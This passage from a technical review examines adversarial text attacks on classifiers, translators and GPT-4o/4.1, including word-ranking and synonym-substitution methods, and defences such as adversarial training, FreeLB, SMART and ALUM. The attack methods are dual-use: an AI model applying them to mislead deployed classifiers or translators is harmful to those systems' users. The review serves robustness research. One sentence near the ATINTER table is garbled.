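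The paper gives conflicting figures for 10 queries. Its introduction reports an average success rate of 43.02% and a BLEU score of 0.22, while a later passage reports success of "over 30%" and a BLEU score of 0.19. The full results in the appendix mostly explain the difference. Success rates there range from 32% to 59% and average 43.15%, while BLEU ranges from 0.19 to 0.27, so the later passage pairs the lower end of the success rates with the best (lowest) BLEU score. It is harder to explain why the introduction gives an average BLEU score of 0.43 on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 when the scores in the results table average 0.32.

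### Did the correct outputs stay the same?

Wang and colleagues assume that a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 ensures that an altered text "retains its true label". Their diagram of the method gives reason to doubt this. For the text "I love you", it lists the candidates "I lve you", "I lovz you" and "I like you". The two typos don't change the correct output for any task. "I like you" is still positive, but its correct label in the Emotion dataset, which separates "love" from "joy", may no longer be "love". The correct French translation also changes, from "Je t'aime" to something like "Je t'aime bien".

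An attack on several tasks needs edits that preserve the ground truth of all of them, so fewer edits are valid than for any one task. Typos often meet this requirement, and CEMA probably uses many. Its paper lists HotFlip and FD as character attacks and TextBugger as one that edits both characters and words, although the VDBA paper describes HotFlip and FD as replacing words. Character edits also accounted for much of CT-GAT's success on distant tasks. If they account for much of CEMA's success too, many of its successes are valid but don't need a deep-level explanation. The published results do not separate character edits from word edits.

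An altered text can get a high similarity score even when its meaning has changed. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, tested an attack that deletes words or replaces them with a language model's suggestions. Against a RoBERTa fact-checking classifier, it succeeded every time, and the altered texts had an average similarity of 0.84 on BLEURT, a measure trained to judge meaning. People rated a sample of altered texts, nearly all aimed at that classifier, and judged that 7% preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense.

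These percentages don't carry over to CEMA, because BLEURT and cosine similarity have different scales and BeamAttack's edits differ from CEMA's. But they show that an automatic threshold can't replace checking the texts. In *LBA*, a more recent paper on attacking single classifiers, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used a language model to assess how well the altered texts preserved meaning. For a multi-task attack, the model would have to check the correct output for each task separately.

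### Models whose set of outputs varies

In September 2025, Wang and colleagues published TDOA, an attack on classifiers whose outputs vary. It also trains its substitute on cluster labels, but uses three clusters instead of two. It pushes each text towards the cluster it least resembles.

Like TextFooler, TDOA ranks words by deleting each in turn, but it scores each word by how much its deletion raises the substitute model's probability for that distant cluster. In the example "Mike hate this awful food", the probability starts at 0.06 and rises most when "hate" or "awful" is deleted. The attacker replaces high-scoring words with synonyms until the substitute model changes its answer or the text's similarity to the original falls to 0.94, a stricter limit than CEMA's.

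For classifiers that return a set of labels, Wang and colleagues measure success as the share of the original labels that disappear:

$$1 - \frac{|Y \cap Y'|}{|Y|}$$

where $Y$ is the set of labels before the attack and $Y'$ the set after it. If "joy, surprise, love" becomes "joy", the score is two thirds. If the classifier keeps all three and wrongly adds "anger", the score is zero.

| Victim | One version | Best of five versions |
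|---|---|---|
| Three multi-label emotion classifiers | 29–53% | 43–76% |
| GPT-4o, tweets | 40.8% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4o, reviews | 32.0% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4.1, tweets | 50.3% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4.1, reviews | 50.8% | 80.7% |

The strongest competing attack on GPT-4o changed the label of 58.0% of tweets and 55.6% of reviews, but made 12 to 17 queries per text. Both GPT models predate TDOA. An attack on them counts as successful if the label changes, so under a strict comparison a switch from "joy" to "happy" would count as an error, although both words describe the same feeling.

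TDOA also treats translation as classification with an unlimited number of labels. With one altered version of each text, it lowered the BLEU scores of three commercial translators by 23% to 41% for French and by 41% to 57% for Chinese. An older attack, PROTES, lowered two of the Chinese scores by more, but its altered texts were much less similar to the originals (about 0.67, compared with 0.87 for TDOA). As with CEMA, part of the drop may come from correct translations of the altered texts.

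Wang and colleagues compared their clustered substitutes with conventional ones, such as other emotion classifiers trained on the same data as the victim. The conventional substitutes resembled the victim more closely, yet their average attack success was 23 to 26 points lower. This seems to favour the theory that broad categories transfer better, but broad categories may also make the attacker alter the text more before stopping. A slight edit may switch an emotion classifier with many labels from "annoyance" to "anger" and end the attack, whereas a substitute with three clusters requires a larger change. Random clusters would help to separate these explanations here too.

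One-hot vectors again worked about as well as learned ones. When the number of clusters rose from two to four, however, CEMA lost about 12 points, while TDOA gained 11 to 12 and altered the texts more. Wang and colleagues attribute TDOA's gain to its targeting the farthest cluster, which is farther away when there are more clusters. That is plausible, but it means neither result shows a natural number of deep-level categories.

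### Cleaning or rewriting the text first

Wang and colleagues tested CEMA against a language model that corrects spelling and grammar before the text reaches the victim, and against classifiers trained on adversarial texts. Both defences weakened the attack without stopping it. Training on texts from the five attacks that VDBA uses cut VDBA's success rate from 46.2% to 23.9% on tweets and from 49.8% to 22.3% on film reviews.

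One defence against TDOA had GPT-4o rewrite each text while keeping its meaning. On tweets, this cut the attack's success rate from 40.8% to 21.4% against GPT-4o and from 50.3% to 36.0% against GPT-4.1. Warning the model in the prompt that the text might be adversarial helped less, lowering the rates to 34.0% and 45.6% respectively. Rewriting can change the wording enough to alter a label, so some of the remaining successes may be errors caused by the defence. Rewriting unaltered tweets in the same way would show how often this happens.

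According to the review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), research on attacks that transfer between text-generation models now concentrates on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce content it should refuse. A jailbreak's success depends on whether the output is harmful, so this research doesn't show whether one altered text can cause a wrong label, a wrong translation and a wrong summary.

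## What does training on adversarial texts protect against?

Retraining classifiers on adversarial texts roughly halved VDBA's success rate, but those texts came from the same five attacks that VDBA uses. Defenders seldom know which attack they will face. The training is more useful if it also protects against attacks it did not include, on texts from other domains, or on other tasks. There is less evidence about other domains than about new attacks, and the least about other tasks.

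### The training loop

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Train the model on ordinary data.
2. Attack the current model, starting from texts in its own training set.
3. Add the altered texts that misled it to the training data, with the labels of the originals.
4. Train on both kinds of text, and return to step 2 if the budget allows.

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, add the loss on the altered text to the ordinary loss:

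$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha\, L(\theta, A(\theta, x, y), y)\big]$$

Here $A(\theta, x, y)$ is the text that the attack finds against the current parameters $\theta$, and $\alpha$, which they set to 1, is the weight of the altered texts.

Three parts of this formula depend on the task. The attack $A$ needs a goal function that recognises errors in the task's kind of output, and a set of allowed edits. The last $y$ needs a rule for labelling the altered text. The original label usually still works for sentiment analysis and for AddSent's distractors, but Han and colleagues needed new parse trees to retrain their parser. A defender who moves to a new task can therefore keep the four steps but has to rebuild the generator of altered texts.

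### Counting the queries

For a text of $n$ words, an attack like TextFooler that tries $k$ candidates for each of $m$ words makes

$$1 + n + mk$$

queries, including one for the original text and one for each deletion. With 200 words, 10 of them attacked and 20 candidates for each, the total is 401. Attacking 20,000 such reviews before an epoch (one pass through the training data) takes about eight million queries, while the epoch itself needs only 20,000 forward and backward passes. The model also changes during the epoch, so the defender has to repeat the attack before the next one. On a translation model each query costs more, because the model has to write a whole sentence.

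The computation needed to generate adversarial texts was a serious obstacle in early work. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) used a genetic algorithm that keeps 60 altered versions of a text and improves them over up to 20 generations. Creating each new version means testing up to four replacement words, so one text can take around 5,000 queries. A successful attack on a film review took 43.5 seconds on average. At that speed, attacking all 25,000 training reviews once would take almost two weeks.

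Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 adversarial reviews to the training set and retrained the sentiment model from scratch. The new model classified almost all of the added reviews correctly, but it was no more robust on the test set. They attributed this to the diversity of the edits their attack can find. The added reviews also made up only about 4% of the training data, and all of them had been generated to fool the old model. The experiment shows that a model can memorise adversarial texts without becoming harder to attack, but it provides little evidence of what a larger and repeated effort would achieve.

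### A2T: a cheaper attack for training

Yoo and Qi designed an attack called A2T (Attacking to Training) to make the loop practical. It ranks words by the size of the loss gradient at each word's embedding. One forward and one backward pass therefore replace all the deletion queries, which halves the number of queries in the example above. A2T also replaces TextFooler's large sentence encoder with a smaller one. In one comparison, TextFooler took 17,268 seconds, TextFooler with gradient ranking took 8,760 and A2T took 5,988. During training, Yoo and Qi also stopped each search after 200 queries and attacked only part of the training set.

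They trained BERT and RoBERTa on three sentiment datasets and on natural language inference, for one ordinary epoch and then three adversarial ones. The table shows attack success rates (in percent) against BERT before and after this training. The attacker searched for new adversarial texts against each model. A2T-MLM is a version of A2T that takes its substitutes from BERT's predictions for a hidden word instead of from synonym embeddings.

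| Attack | Long film reviews (IMDB) | Short film reviews (MR) | Yelp reviews | Inference (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T, used in training | 42.9 → 12.7 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 25.4 → 11.5 | 53.3 → 15.6 |
| A2T-MLM | 76.6 → 61.7 | 37.7 → 33.2 | 47.1 → 42.5 | 77.9 → 76.7 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 97.5 → 92.2 |
| BAE | 60.5 → 46.7 | 52.6 → 51.5 | 37.8 → 34.4 | 76.7 → 75.9 |
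| PWWS | 87.5 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 80.4 | 67.9 → 65.4 | 98.5 → 97.5 |
| PSO | 43.8 → 16.5 | 81.6 → 73.2 | 40.3 → 26.4 | 92.1 → 89.1 |

As Yoo and Qi stress, training with A2T or A2T-MLM made nearly all the attacks from the literature less successful, but most of the reductions were small. On long film reviews, the success rates of the five unseen attacks fell by 14 to 27 points. On the other three datasets, 11 of the 15 success rates fell by less than five points and one rose slightly.

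Text length may explain part of this. A2T can change at most 10% of the words, or two words in a typical short review. TextFooler has no such limit, so on short texts it can make edits unlike those the model was trained on.

Testing a retrained model only on stored adversarial texts can make the defence look far better than it is. Yoo and Qi collected texts that had fooled the ordinary BERT model and gave them to the retrained one, which correctly classified 94% of the long film reviews TextFooler had altered. But when TextFooler searched for new changes that would fool the retrained model, it succeeded 66% of the time.

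### Synonyms or a language model's guesses

Training with A2T-MLM protected best against attacks that find substitutes in the same way. On inference, it cut the success rate of BAE, which also takes its substitutes from BERT, from 76.7% to 60.9%, while training with the synonym version left it at 75.9%. Against TextFooler on Yelp, however, A2T-MLM training raised the attack's success rate from 55.9% to 67.7%.

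A2T-MLM also lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary text, by about half a point on Yelp and 2.4 points on inference, where changing one word most easily changes the correct label. The synonym version left accuracy about the same or slightly higher. Yoo and Qi attribute A2T-MLM's losses to its language model, which proposes words that fit the context whether or not they preserve the meaning, so some of the altered texts have the wrong label.

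The same fault may distort the measurement of robustness. RoBERTa, usually the more accurate model, looked more vulnerable than BERT to A2T-MLM but less vulnerable to A2T. Yoo and Qi suggest that when an attack changes a text's correct label, RoBERTa gives the new label more often than BERT does, and the attack counts that answer as an error.

### A generator trained against a discriminator

Another way to save queries is to train a generator once and use its output for several models. Liu and Sun (2023), in *End-to-end Adversarial Sample Generation for Data Augmentation*, do this with a method called A3, which has three parts. The first network marks the words to change, and the second rewrites the text at those positions. The third, the discriminator $D$, is a classifier trained on the task's data. During training, $D$ stays fixed while the other two networks learn to lower

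$$\ell_{adv} = 1 - |D(x') - D(x)|^2$$

which rewards them for changing the discriminator's output. Further terms in the loss limit the share of changed words and penalise changes in meaning and bad grammar.

Because the generator never queries the model being protected, a defender can use the same texts for both BERT and DistilBERT. Generating them took 4 to 27 minutes per dataset, compared with 36 to 111 hours for A2T, although the shorter times appear to exclude training the generator. A new task still needs its own discriminator and another round of training. Liu and Sun suggest that several tasks might be able to share the rewriting network if it were given a richer set of instructions, but they leave this to future work.

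They compared A3 with A2T on film reviews, question pairs and inference. A3 training raised BERT's accuracy under A3's own attack from 69.3% to 92.2% on film reviews and from 58.3% to 86.2% on inference. It also raised accuracy by 1 to 10 points against TextFooler, BAE and PWWS, which were not used in training. A2T did worse here than in Yoo and Qi's own tests, with changes in accuracy under those three attacks ranging from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 4. Differences in how long each attack could search may explain some of the disagreement.

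Even with A3, the model's accuracy under attack by TextFooler was 12% on film reviews and 1.9% on inference. The loss above also rewards any change in the discriminator's output, including a correct one. Because the generated texts may be noisy, Liu and Sun give them less weight in training, but they report no human check of the labels.

### How different can an unseen attack be?

*destroR*, the benchmark for Bangla classifiers, compares training on one attack with training on several. It reports that attacks succeeded least often after training on all of them together, but BAE still succeeded 51.7% of the time, down from 56.2% with narrower training. It has no matching figures for undefended models, so its results don't show how much the training helped overall.

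In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained a BERT spam filter on two kinds of altered message, one with extra characters and one with invisible characters, and tested it on seven other kinds. They compared it with a filter trained on all the attacks. The narrowly trained filter was at most 2.3 points behind on five attacks that edit ordinary letters, spaces or words, but 19.8 points behind on homoglyphs, which are letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones. Salman and colleagues conclude that the protection is largely limited to a family of edits.

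Their figures for the undefended filter suggest a different reading, because it already caught 94% to 97% of the messages altered in those five ways, which left little room for improvement. It caught only 41.3% of the messages altered with homoglyphs. The narrow training raised this to 79.7% and the full training to 99.5%, so the narrow training achieved about two thirds of the full training's gain on a kind of edit that its training data had not included.

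However, the training examples came only from altered spam. A filter could learn from them that strange characters mean spam, which would help against homoglyphs without making the filter better at classifying the text by its content. Researchers could check whether this happened by altering legitimate messages in the same way and counting how many the filter blocks.

Attackers can also respond to a defence by searching longer. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied this on six classification tasks, using attacks that append a string of tokens to the input. Two of the tasks are designed so that the string cannot change the correct label, and the researchers checked a sample from the others by hand. When attacker and defender both doubled their computing power, the attacks succeeded more often at every model size tested. The attacker's advantage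 shrank as models grew, and larger models' protection often transferred better to a new kind of attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders might eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

### Edits that change the label on purpose

Adversarial training that keeps each text's original label can't teach a model to change its answer when an edit changes the correct one. To teach that, the defender needs slightly edited texts with new labels, which researchers call a contrast set.

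In *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets*, Lin (2025) used the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to write such edits for inference. Lin took 1,500 sentence pairs from the SNLI test set, 500 for each of the three labels, and had Gemini rewrite the second sentence of each pair to fit each of the other two labels. Lin then added the resulting 3,000 pairs to 550,000 ordinary ones in the training data of a small ELECTRA model. The table shows the model's error rates.

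| Test data | Without contrast set | With contrast set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI test set | 11.0% | 10.9% |
| Original contrast set | 16.8% | 9.4% |
| New contrast set | 15.0% | 12.1% |

We can learn little from the large improvement in the middle row, because the model had trained on those pairs. The first row isn't a clean test either, because the contrast set was built from 1,500 of the pairs in the ordinary test set.

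The new contrast set is the better test. Error rates fell for all six kinds of label change, though less than on the original set. The training corrected the model's predictions on 4.7% of the new pairs and introduced errors on another 1.7%. Accuracy improved most on pairs edited into contradictions, but more than half of the new errors were on neutral pairs. In one of these, the model apparently treated a dinosaur in the woods as contradicting a sentence about a dinosaur exhibit at a zoo. Lin suspects a slight bias towards "contradiction", but notes that some of the categories are small.

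A language model generated both contrast sets, so the classifier may also have learned that model's habits of wording. Two of the corrected examples rely on the phrase "fewer than four". Testing on edits written by people would help to rule this out.

Earlier work with human-written edits was less encouraging. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that training on the edited examples helped no more than training on a similar amount of ordinary data, and sometimes made models less robust on difficult examples.

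Joshi and He (2021) offer a reason in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose a picture caption about two children eating pizza is paired with a second sentence that follows from it. If an editor changes "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence, the label changes from entailment to contradiction while every other word stays the same. A model trained on many such edits learns to rely on verbs and ignore the other words, including "two", so it may miss the contradiction when someone changes "two" to "three".

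They make this precise with a simple linear model. Let the features that truly determine the label have a combined strength of 1, and let $s$ be the strength of those that the edits change. Under their assumptions, training on the edits gives a larger error than training without them if

$$s < \frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6} \approx 0.77$$

so edits that cover half of the relevant features would do more harm than good.

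Joshi and He's experiments with RoBERTa show the same effect in some cases but not others. On inference, a model trained on inserted words scored 79.3% on new insertions. On replaced words it scored 67.8%, below the 75.2% scored by a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, training on replaced words also helped with replaced phrases, raising accuracy from 69.0% to 80.8%, but training on negations lowered accuracy on replaced words from 65.8% to 63.2%. They also found that training on more kinds of edit, with the same number of examples, improved accuracy on a different inference dataset.

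### New domains

Yoo and Qi tested their retrained models on other datasets for the same task. For example, they used Yelp reviews to test a model trained on film reviews. A2T training raised accuracy in six of eight cases, each time by less than a percentage point. But the test texts were unaltered, so the results measure accuracy on new subject matter, not resistance to attack on those datasets.

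Datta's experiments come closer, because the classifiers were tested on altered reviews of products they had not trained on. Adversarial training helped, but again the gain may come partly from better handling of the new subject matter.

### Other tasks

Very few experiments test whether a defence trained on one task protects a model for another. One obstacle is that a sentiment classifier retrained on adversarial texts can't tag entities until the defender gives it a new output layer and trains it again, which may undo the protection.

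Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, studied models trained on one dataset and then another, using datasets on hate speech, political bias and gender bias. Even without adversarial training, the extra training stage often made models easier to attack. For eight of the ten models, attack success rose in more than half of the training sequences.

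Turbal and colleagues also trained BERT on all three datasets in turn, both with adversarial texts as 10% of the training data and without them. After training on the last dataset, the A2T attack's success rate was lower with the adversarial texts on gender bias (26.4% against 33.1%) and political bias (28.2% against 29.7%), but higher on hate speech (25.3% against 21.6%). They describe the protection as strongest on the first dataset, hate speech, which these figures contradict. They appear to have added adversarial texts at every stage, so the experiment can't show whether protection learned on one dataset survived training on the next. All three tasks also use the same two labels, biased and not biased.

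General language models don't need a new output layer for each task. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (Alajrami, Tan and Aletras, 2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on instructions with deleted, shuffled or misspelt words, then tested them on separate benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. When all the test instructions were damaged too, training on damaged instructions instead of clean ones usually changed accuracy by less than 1.5 points, and the largest gain was 3.2 points. The damage was random, so these small gains may not hold against an attacker who picks the most harmful edit.

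In the most direct test, *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) trained a separate sequence-to-sequence model, ATINTER, to turn texts altered by TextFooler back into the originals before they reach the classifier. They trained one version of it on short film reviews (SST-2) and used it unchanged in front of BERT classifiers for other datasets. The table shows the share of TextFooler's attacks that failed.

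| Dataset | No defence | Rewriter trained on SST-2 | Rewriter trained on the dataset itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 10.7% | 29.3% | 21.1% |
| News topics | 18.2% | 30.8% | 73.0% |
| Inference | 1.1% | 2.8% | 16.1% |

The MR result does not test transfer to a new task and barely tests transfer to a new domain, because SST-2 consists of sentences from the same collection of reviews. On news topics, the rewriter trained for a different task achieved about a quarter of the gain of one trained for that task, and on inference about a ninth. Ordinary adversarial training helped little in the same study even when the task stayed the same, raising the share of failed attacks on SST-2 only from 4.8% to 5.7%. Gupta and colleagues tested only classification and name question answering as a case still to be tested.

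## Can a defence be made once and reused across tasks?

Training on altered texts is hard to reuse across tasks because each task needs its own search for edits and its own rule for labelling the results. A defender can avoid both by shifting the embeddings that represent the words instead of changing the words themselves. A defender can also simplify every text before it reaches the model, so that many altered versions become the same input.

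Some of these defences use the same code on any task, but the defender has to train again each time. Others produce something that people can reuse on new tasks, such as a pretrained model or a table of word codes.

### Shifting the embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, brought this kind of adversarial training from images to text. Join the embeddings of all the words in a text into one long vector $s$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the model's loss with respect to $s$. The perturbation is

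$$r = \epsilon \, \frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

The vector $r$ has length $\epsilon$ and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. This quickly approximates the inner maximisation in the formula of Mądry and colleagues. The model then trains on both $s$ and $s + r$, with the same label.

In an invented two-dimensional example, a review consists of the word "good", whose embedding is (0.6, 0.3). The classifier computes the score $z = 3v_1 + 4v_2$ from the embedding $(v_1, v_2)$ and gives "positive" the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The score is 3.0, so the probability is 0.95. The gradient of the loss is about (−0.14, −0.19), which has length 0.24. Scaling the gradient to length $\epsilon = 0.5$ gives the perturbation (−0.3, −0.4), which moves the embedding to (0.3, −0.1). The score falls to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62. Training then adjusts the classifier to raise that probability again.

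A random shift of the same length may leave the score unchanged. For example, moving the embedding by (0.4, −0.3) keeps the score at 3.0. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is nearly always close to perpendicular to the gradient, so random noise is a much weaker test. When Miyato and colleagues trained a classifier on long film reviews, training with random shifts lowered its error rate from 7.39% to 7.20%, while training with adversarial shifts lowered it to 6.21%.

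Miyato and colleagues also used virtual adversarial training, a version that needs no labels. It replaces the loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. The attacker looks for the shift that most changes the model's own prediction, and training then reduces that change. The search has to start from a small random shift because the divergence and its gradient are both zero when the two inputs are identical.

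The label-free version can learn from unlabelled reviews. It lowered the error rate on long reviews further, to 5.91%, but raised it on short reviews from 17.9% to 19.1%. The short-review dataset has few labelled sentences, and Miyato and colleagues suspect that the unlabelled text outweighed them.

The training also rearranged the embeddings. Before it, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", since both words fit the same sentences. Afterwards it was 19th or 21st, depending on the version.

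### Why the same step runs on any task

The step requires only a loss, which every model trained by gradient descent has. The loss adds up the errors on all the tags for a tagger, or on the words of the reference translation for a translator. The step doesn't add, remove or reorder words, so every tag still belongs to its word. Einolghozati, Mohit and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems*, mention earlier work that used the step for part-of-speech tagging and relation extraction. Miyato and colleagues tested it only on classification but suggest translation as a further use.

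In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) assume that a small shift in the embeddings should not change the prediction. They saw no reliable way to edit words without changing the label unless people checked the results. One of their test tasks asks whether a sentence is grammatical, so a typo or a clumsy synonym could easily change the correct answer. Shifting the embeddings leaves the sentence as it was, and of the eight tasks on which they tested the large model RoBERTa, this one gained most, rising from 67.6 to 71.1.

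But the shifted vector usually matches no word. Nobody can read it and say what its correct label is, so it is not an adversarial example by this report's definition. Miyato and colleagues proposed their method only as a way to make classifiers more accurate, and no longer as a defence, because an attacker presumably has no access to the embeddings.

Zhu and colleagues call their embedding attack "strictly stronger" than one that edits text, because it can produce vectors that no text produces. But its size limit excludes many changes that a text attacker can make. In the example above, suppose "decent" has the embedding (0.1, −0.3). It is 0.78 from "good", which is outside the radius of 0.5, so training never covers it. The original classifier gives "decent" a positive probability of only 0.29. A larger radius would include the synonym, but it might also include "bad", for which the label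 would be wrong.

Other attacks don't resemble a shift, because they can change the number of vectors. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) points out that a typo can do this in BERT, which splits misspelt words into varying numbers of pieces. AddSent, the distractor attack on reading comprehension, adds a whole sentence.

### FreeLB and SMART

A defender can find a more damaging shift by repeating the step several times and pulling the result back whenever it goes beyond the limit. With $K$ steps, this takes $K$ passes forward and back through the model, and the usual method then updates the model's parameters using only the final shift. FreeLB, the method of Zhu and colleagues, also collects the parameter gradients along the way, at almost no extra cost. In effect it trains on the average loss

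$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{t=0}^{K-1} L(\theta, s + \delta_t, y)$$

where $\delta_t$ is the shift after $t$ steps. This is like training on a batch $K$ times as large. On GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised the overall score of a BERT model from 78.3 to 79.4.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much the loss could rise when the embeddings moved within a small radius. On three tasks, the median rise was 41% to 77% smaller with FreeLB than with ordinary training. This shows robustness to shifted embeddings, but they did not run any attacks that edit text.

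*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) penalises the largest change in the model's output within the radius, much like the label-free version of Miyato and colleagues' method. A small part of *SMART* depends on the task, because it measures the change with a two-way Kullback–Leibler divergence if the output is a label, and with a squared difference if it is a number, such as a rating of how similar two sentences are.

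*SMART* also limits how far the model's predictions can move between updates, so its gains don't come from the perturbations alone. With BERT, it raised scores by 3.6 to 7.7 points on three GLUE datasets with fewer than 10,000 training examples, and by at most 1.6 points on the four largest datasets. Jiang and colleagues designed the method to stop large models from overfitting small datasets, and these results fit that aim.

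### Perturbing before anyone has chosen a task

FreeLB and SMART work during fine-tuning, when a pretrained model learns a particular task, so each new task needs another round of adversarial training. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) applies the perturbations during pretraining instead. Anyone can then fine-tune the resulting model in the ordinary way.

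During pretraining, BERT learns to predict hidden words, with the original word as the label. Other words often fit just as well. For example, both "quick" and "slow" make sense in "the service was ___". Liu and colleagues' method, ALUM, therefore uses the label-free version of adversarial training, which penalises changes in the model's predictions instead of departures from the original word.

"Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models" describes a BERT model pretrained for a million steps, with the paper's adversarial training method, ALUM, switched on for the second half. Each step with ALUM takes about one and a half times as long as an ordinary one, so the paper also includes a comparison model trained without ALUM for 1.6 million steps. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, the F1 score was 88.5 for standard BERT, 89.6 for the model with longer training and 90.8 for ALUM.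 Nearly half of ALUM's gain over standard BERT could have come from the extra computing time.

ALUM also raised F1 by 0.8 to 2.3 points on three biomedical entity-tagging datasets, although the model was pretrained only on Wikipedia. Here Liu and colleagues compared ALUM only with standard BERT, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

### Ordinary accuracy on other kinds of task

A defence's code may run unchanged on every task, but its benefit varies. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, fine-tuned BERT on seven tasks, with and without perturbations. The table shows scores on unaltered text. CreAT is their own method.

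| Task | No perturbation | Plain adversarial training | FreeLB | CreAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (MNLI) | 84.3 | 85.2 | 85.5 | 85.3 |
| Question pairs (QQP) | 71.6 | 72.9 | 73.1 | 73.0 |
| Entity tagging (WNUT) | 48.6 | 49.7 | 48.2 | 49.9 |
| Dialogue comprehension (DREAM) | 63.0 | 63.8 | 64.1 | 66.0 |
| Commonsense: HellaSWAG | 39.4 | 36.0 | 39.8 | 40.5 |
| Commonsense: AlphaNLI | 65.2 | 64.9 | 65.3 | 67.0 |
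| Reading comprehension (RACE) | 65.3 | 63.0 | 62.8 | 68.0 |

All the methods improved scores on the two sentence-pair tasks in the first rows. On RACE, plain adversarial training and FreeLB each lowered the score by more than two points. Tagging scores varied by about a point between runs, so the small differences in that row may be due to chance.

Wu and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing the model into an encoder, which turns the words into vectors that reflect their context, and a small classifier, which turns those vectors into an answer. They measured how much the perturbations moved the encoder's output on four tasks. Plain adversarial training moved it a lot for inference and film reviews. For DREAM and HellaSWAG, it moved the output hardly more than random noise did, even though the loss rose sharply. On those two tasks, the perturbation had mostly fooled the classifier,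 and the encoder learned little from it.

CreAT therefore searches for a shift $\delta$ that also disturbs the encoder. It maximises

$$L(\theta, s + \delta, y) - \tau \cos\big(h(s), h(s + \delta)\big)$$

where $h$ is the encoder's output, $\cos$ is the cosine similarity and $\tau$ sets the weight of the second term. With $\tau = 0$, this is plain adversarial training.

CreAT had a higher score than ordinary training on all seven tasks, but the best direction for the shift still seems to depend on the task. When Wu and colleagues dropped the loss and disturbed only the encoder, AlphaNLI still improved slightly, from 65.2 to 65.7, while inference fell from 84.3 to 83.5. The settings matter too. FreeLB scored 36.6 or 39.8 on HellaSWAG, depending on the step size. A defender who moves one of these methods to a new task can keep the code but may have to tune it again. (Later work perturbs the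 internal activations of large language models in a similar way.)

In *RanAT4BIE*, Chen, Lv and Su (2025) tried four methods on biomedical text, starting from PubMedBERT, a model pretrained on medical papers. The methods were the single step of Miyato and colleagues, the repeated step, FreeLB and *SMART*. Averaged over the four methods, F1 rose by 0.2 to 0.9 points on four entity-tagging datasets, and by 0.6 and 1.6 points on two datasets for identifying how two named substances are related. The largest reported gain, 3.89 points, is doubtful because the paper's two tables give different scores, 81.13 and 79.42, for the best result on one of these last two datasets.

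They also tried perturbing only a random half of the training batches, and average scores stayed within half a point of those from full adversarial training. By their calculation, this saves 25% of the computation for the single-step method, and the saving approaches 50% as the number of steps grows. The same formula gives a saving of 37.5% for three steps. They describe the trained models as more robust but report no test on altered text.

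### Robustness to altered text

Liu et al. and Wu et al. tested their models on difficult texts. ANLI contains inference pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models, and AdvGLUE contains altered versions of GLUE examples. The table compares BERT with two models pretrained for longer, one with perturbations and one without.

| Test set | BERT | Longer ordinary pretraining | Pretraining with perturbations |
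|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent, F1 | 54.0 | 56.2 | 60.4 (ALUM) |
| ANLI | 47.4 | 47.8 | 50.1 (ALUM) |
| AdvGLUE | 35.4 | 36.4 | 39.1 (CreAT) |

ALUM also did better on ordinary SQuAD, so part of its improvement on AddSent reflects better reading in general. The gap between ordinary and AddSent scores was 33.4 points for the model with longer training and 30.4 for ALUM, so the perturbations closed about a tenth of the gap. Wang and Bansal's training on varied distractors helped another model far more, but only with one attack on one task. ALUM's smaller gains came from a single pretrained model on several tasks.

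The gains are also uneven. CreAT raised the average AdvGLUE score of DeBERTa, a stronger model than BERT, from 59.1 to 61.1, but DeBERTa's score on one of the inference datasets fell from 78.9 to 72.0.

All three test sets are fixed collections, and neither paper ran an attack that searched for new errors in the trained models. Yoo and Qi found that a model can do well on stored adversarial texts and still fail often when an attacker searches again. The figures are therefore evidence of a modest gain on hard examples, but little evidence of how well the models would resist a determined attacker.

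### Defending a sentence label and word tags together

Einolghozati and colleagues tested a defence on real altered sentences, using a model with two kinds of output. A voice assistant has to classify a request's intent, which is what the request is for, and tag its slots, which are the words that give the details. In "What's the weather in Sydney today", the intent is to find the weather, and the slots are "Sydney" (location) and "today" (time). The output counts as correct only if the intent and every slot are right.

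To make test sentences, they translated requests into Czech or Spanish and back into English, using three combinations of translator and language. They made a fourth set with a network that reproduces its input with some noise. They kept the new sentences that changed the model's predicted intent, and people labelled these from scratch because a paraphrase can change the intent. For example, "Cancel the alarm" and "Pause the alarm" are close in meaning but call for different actions.

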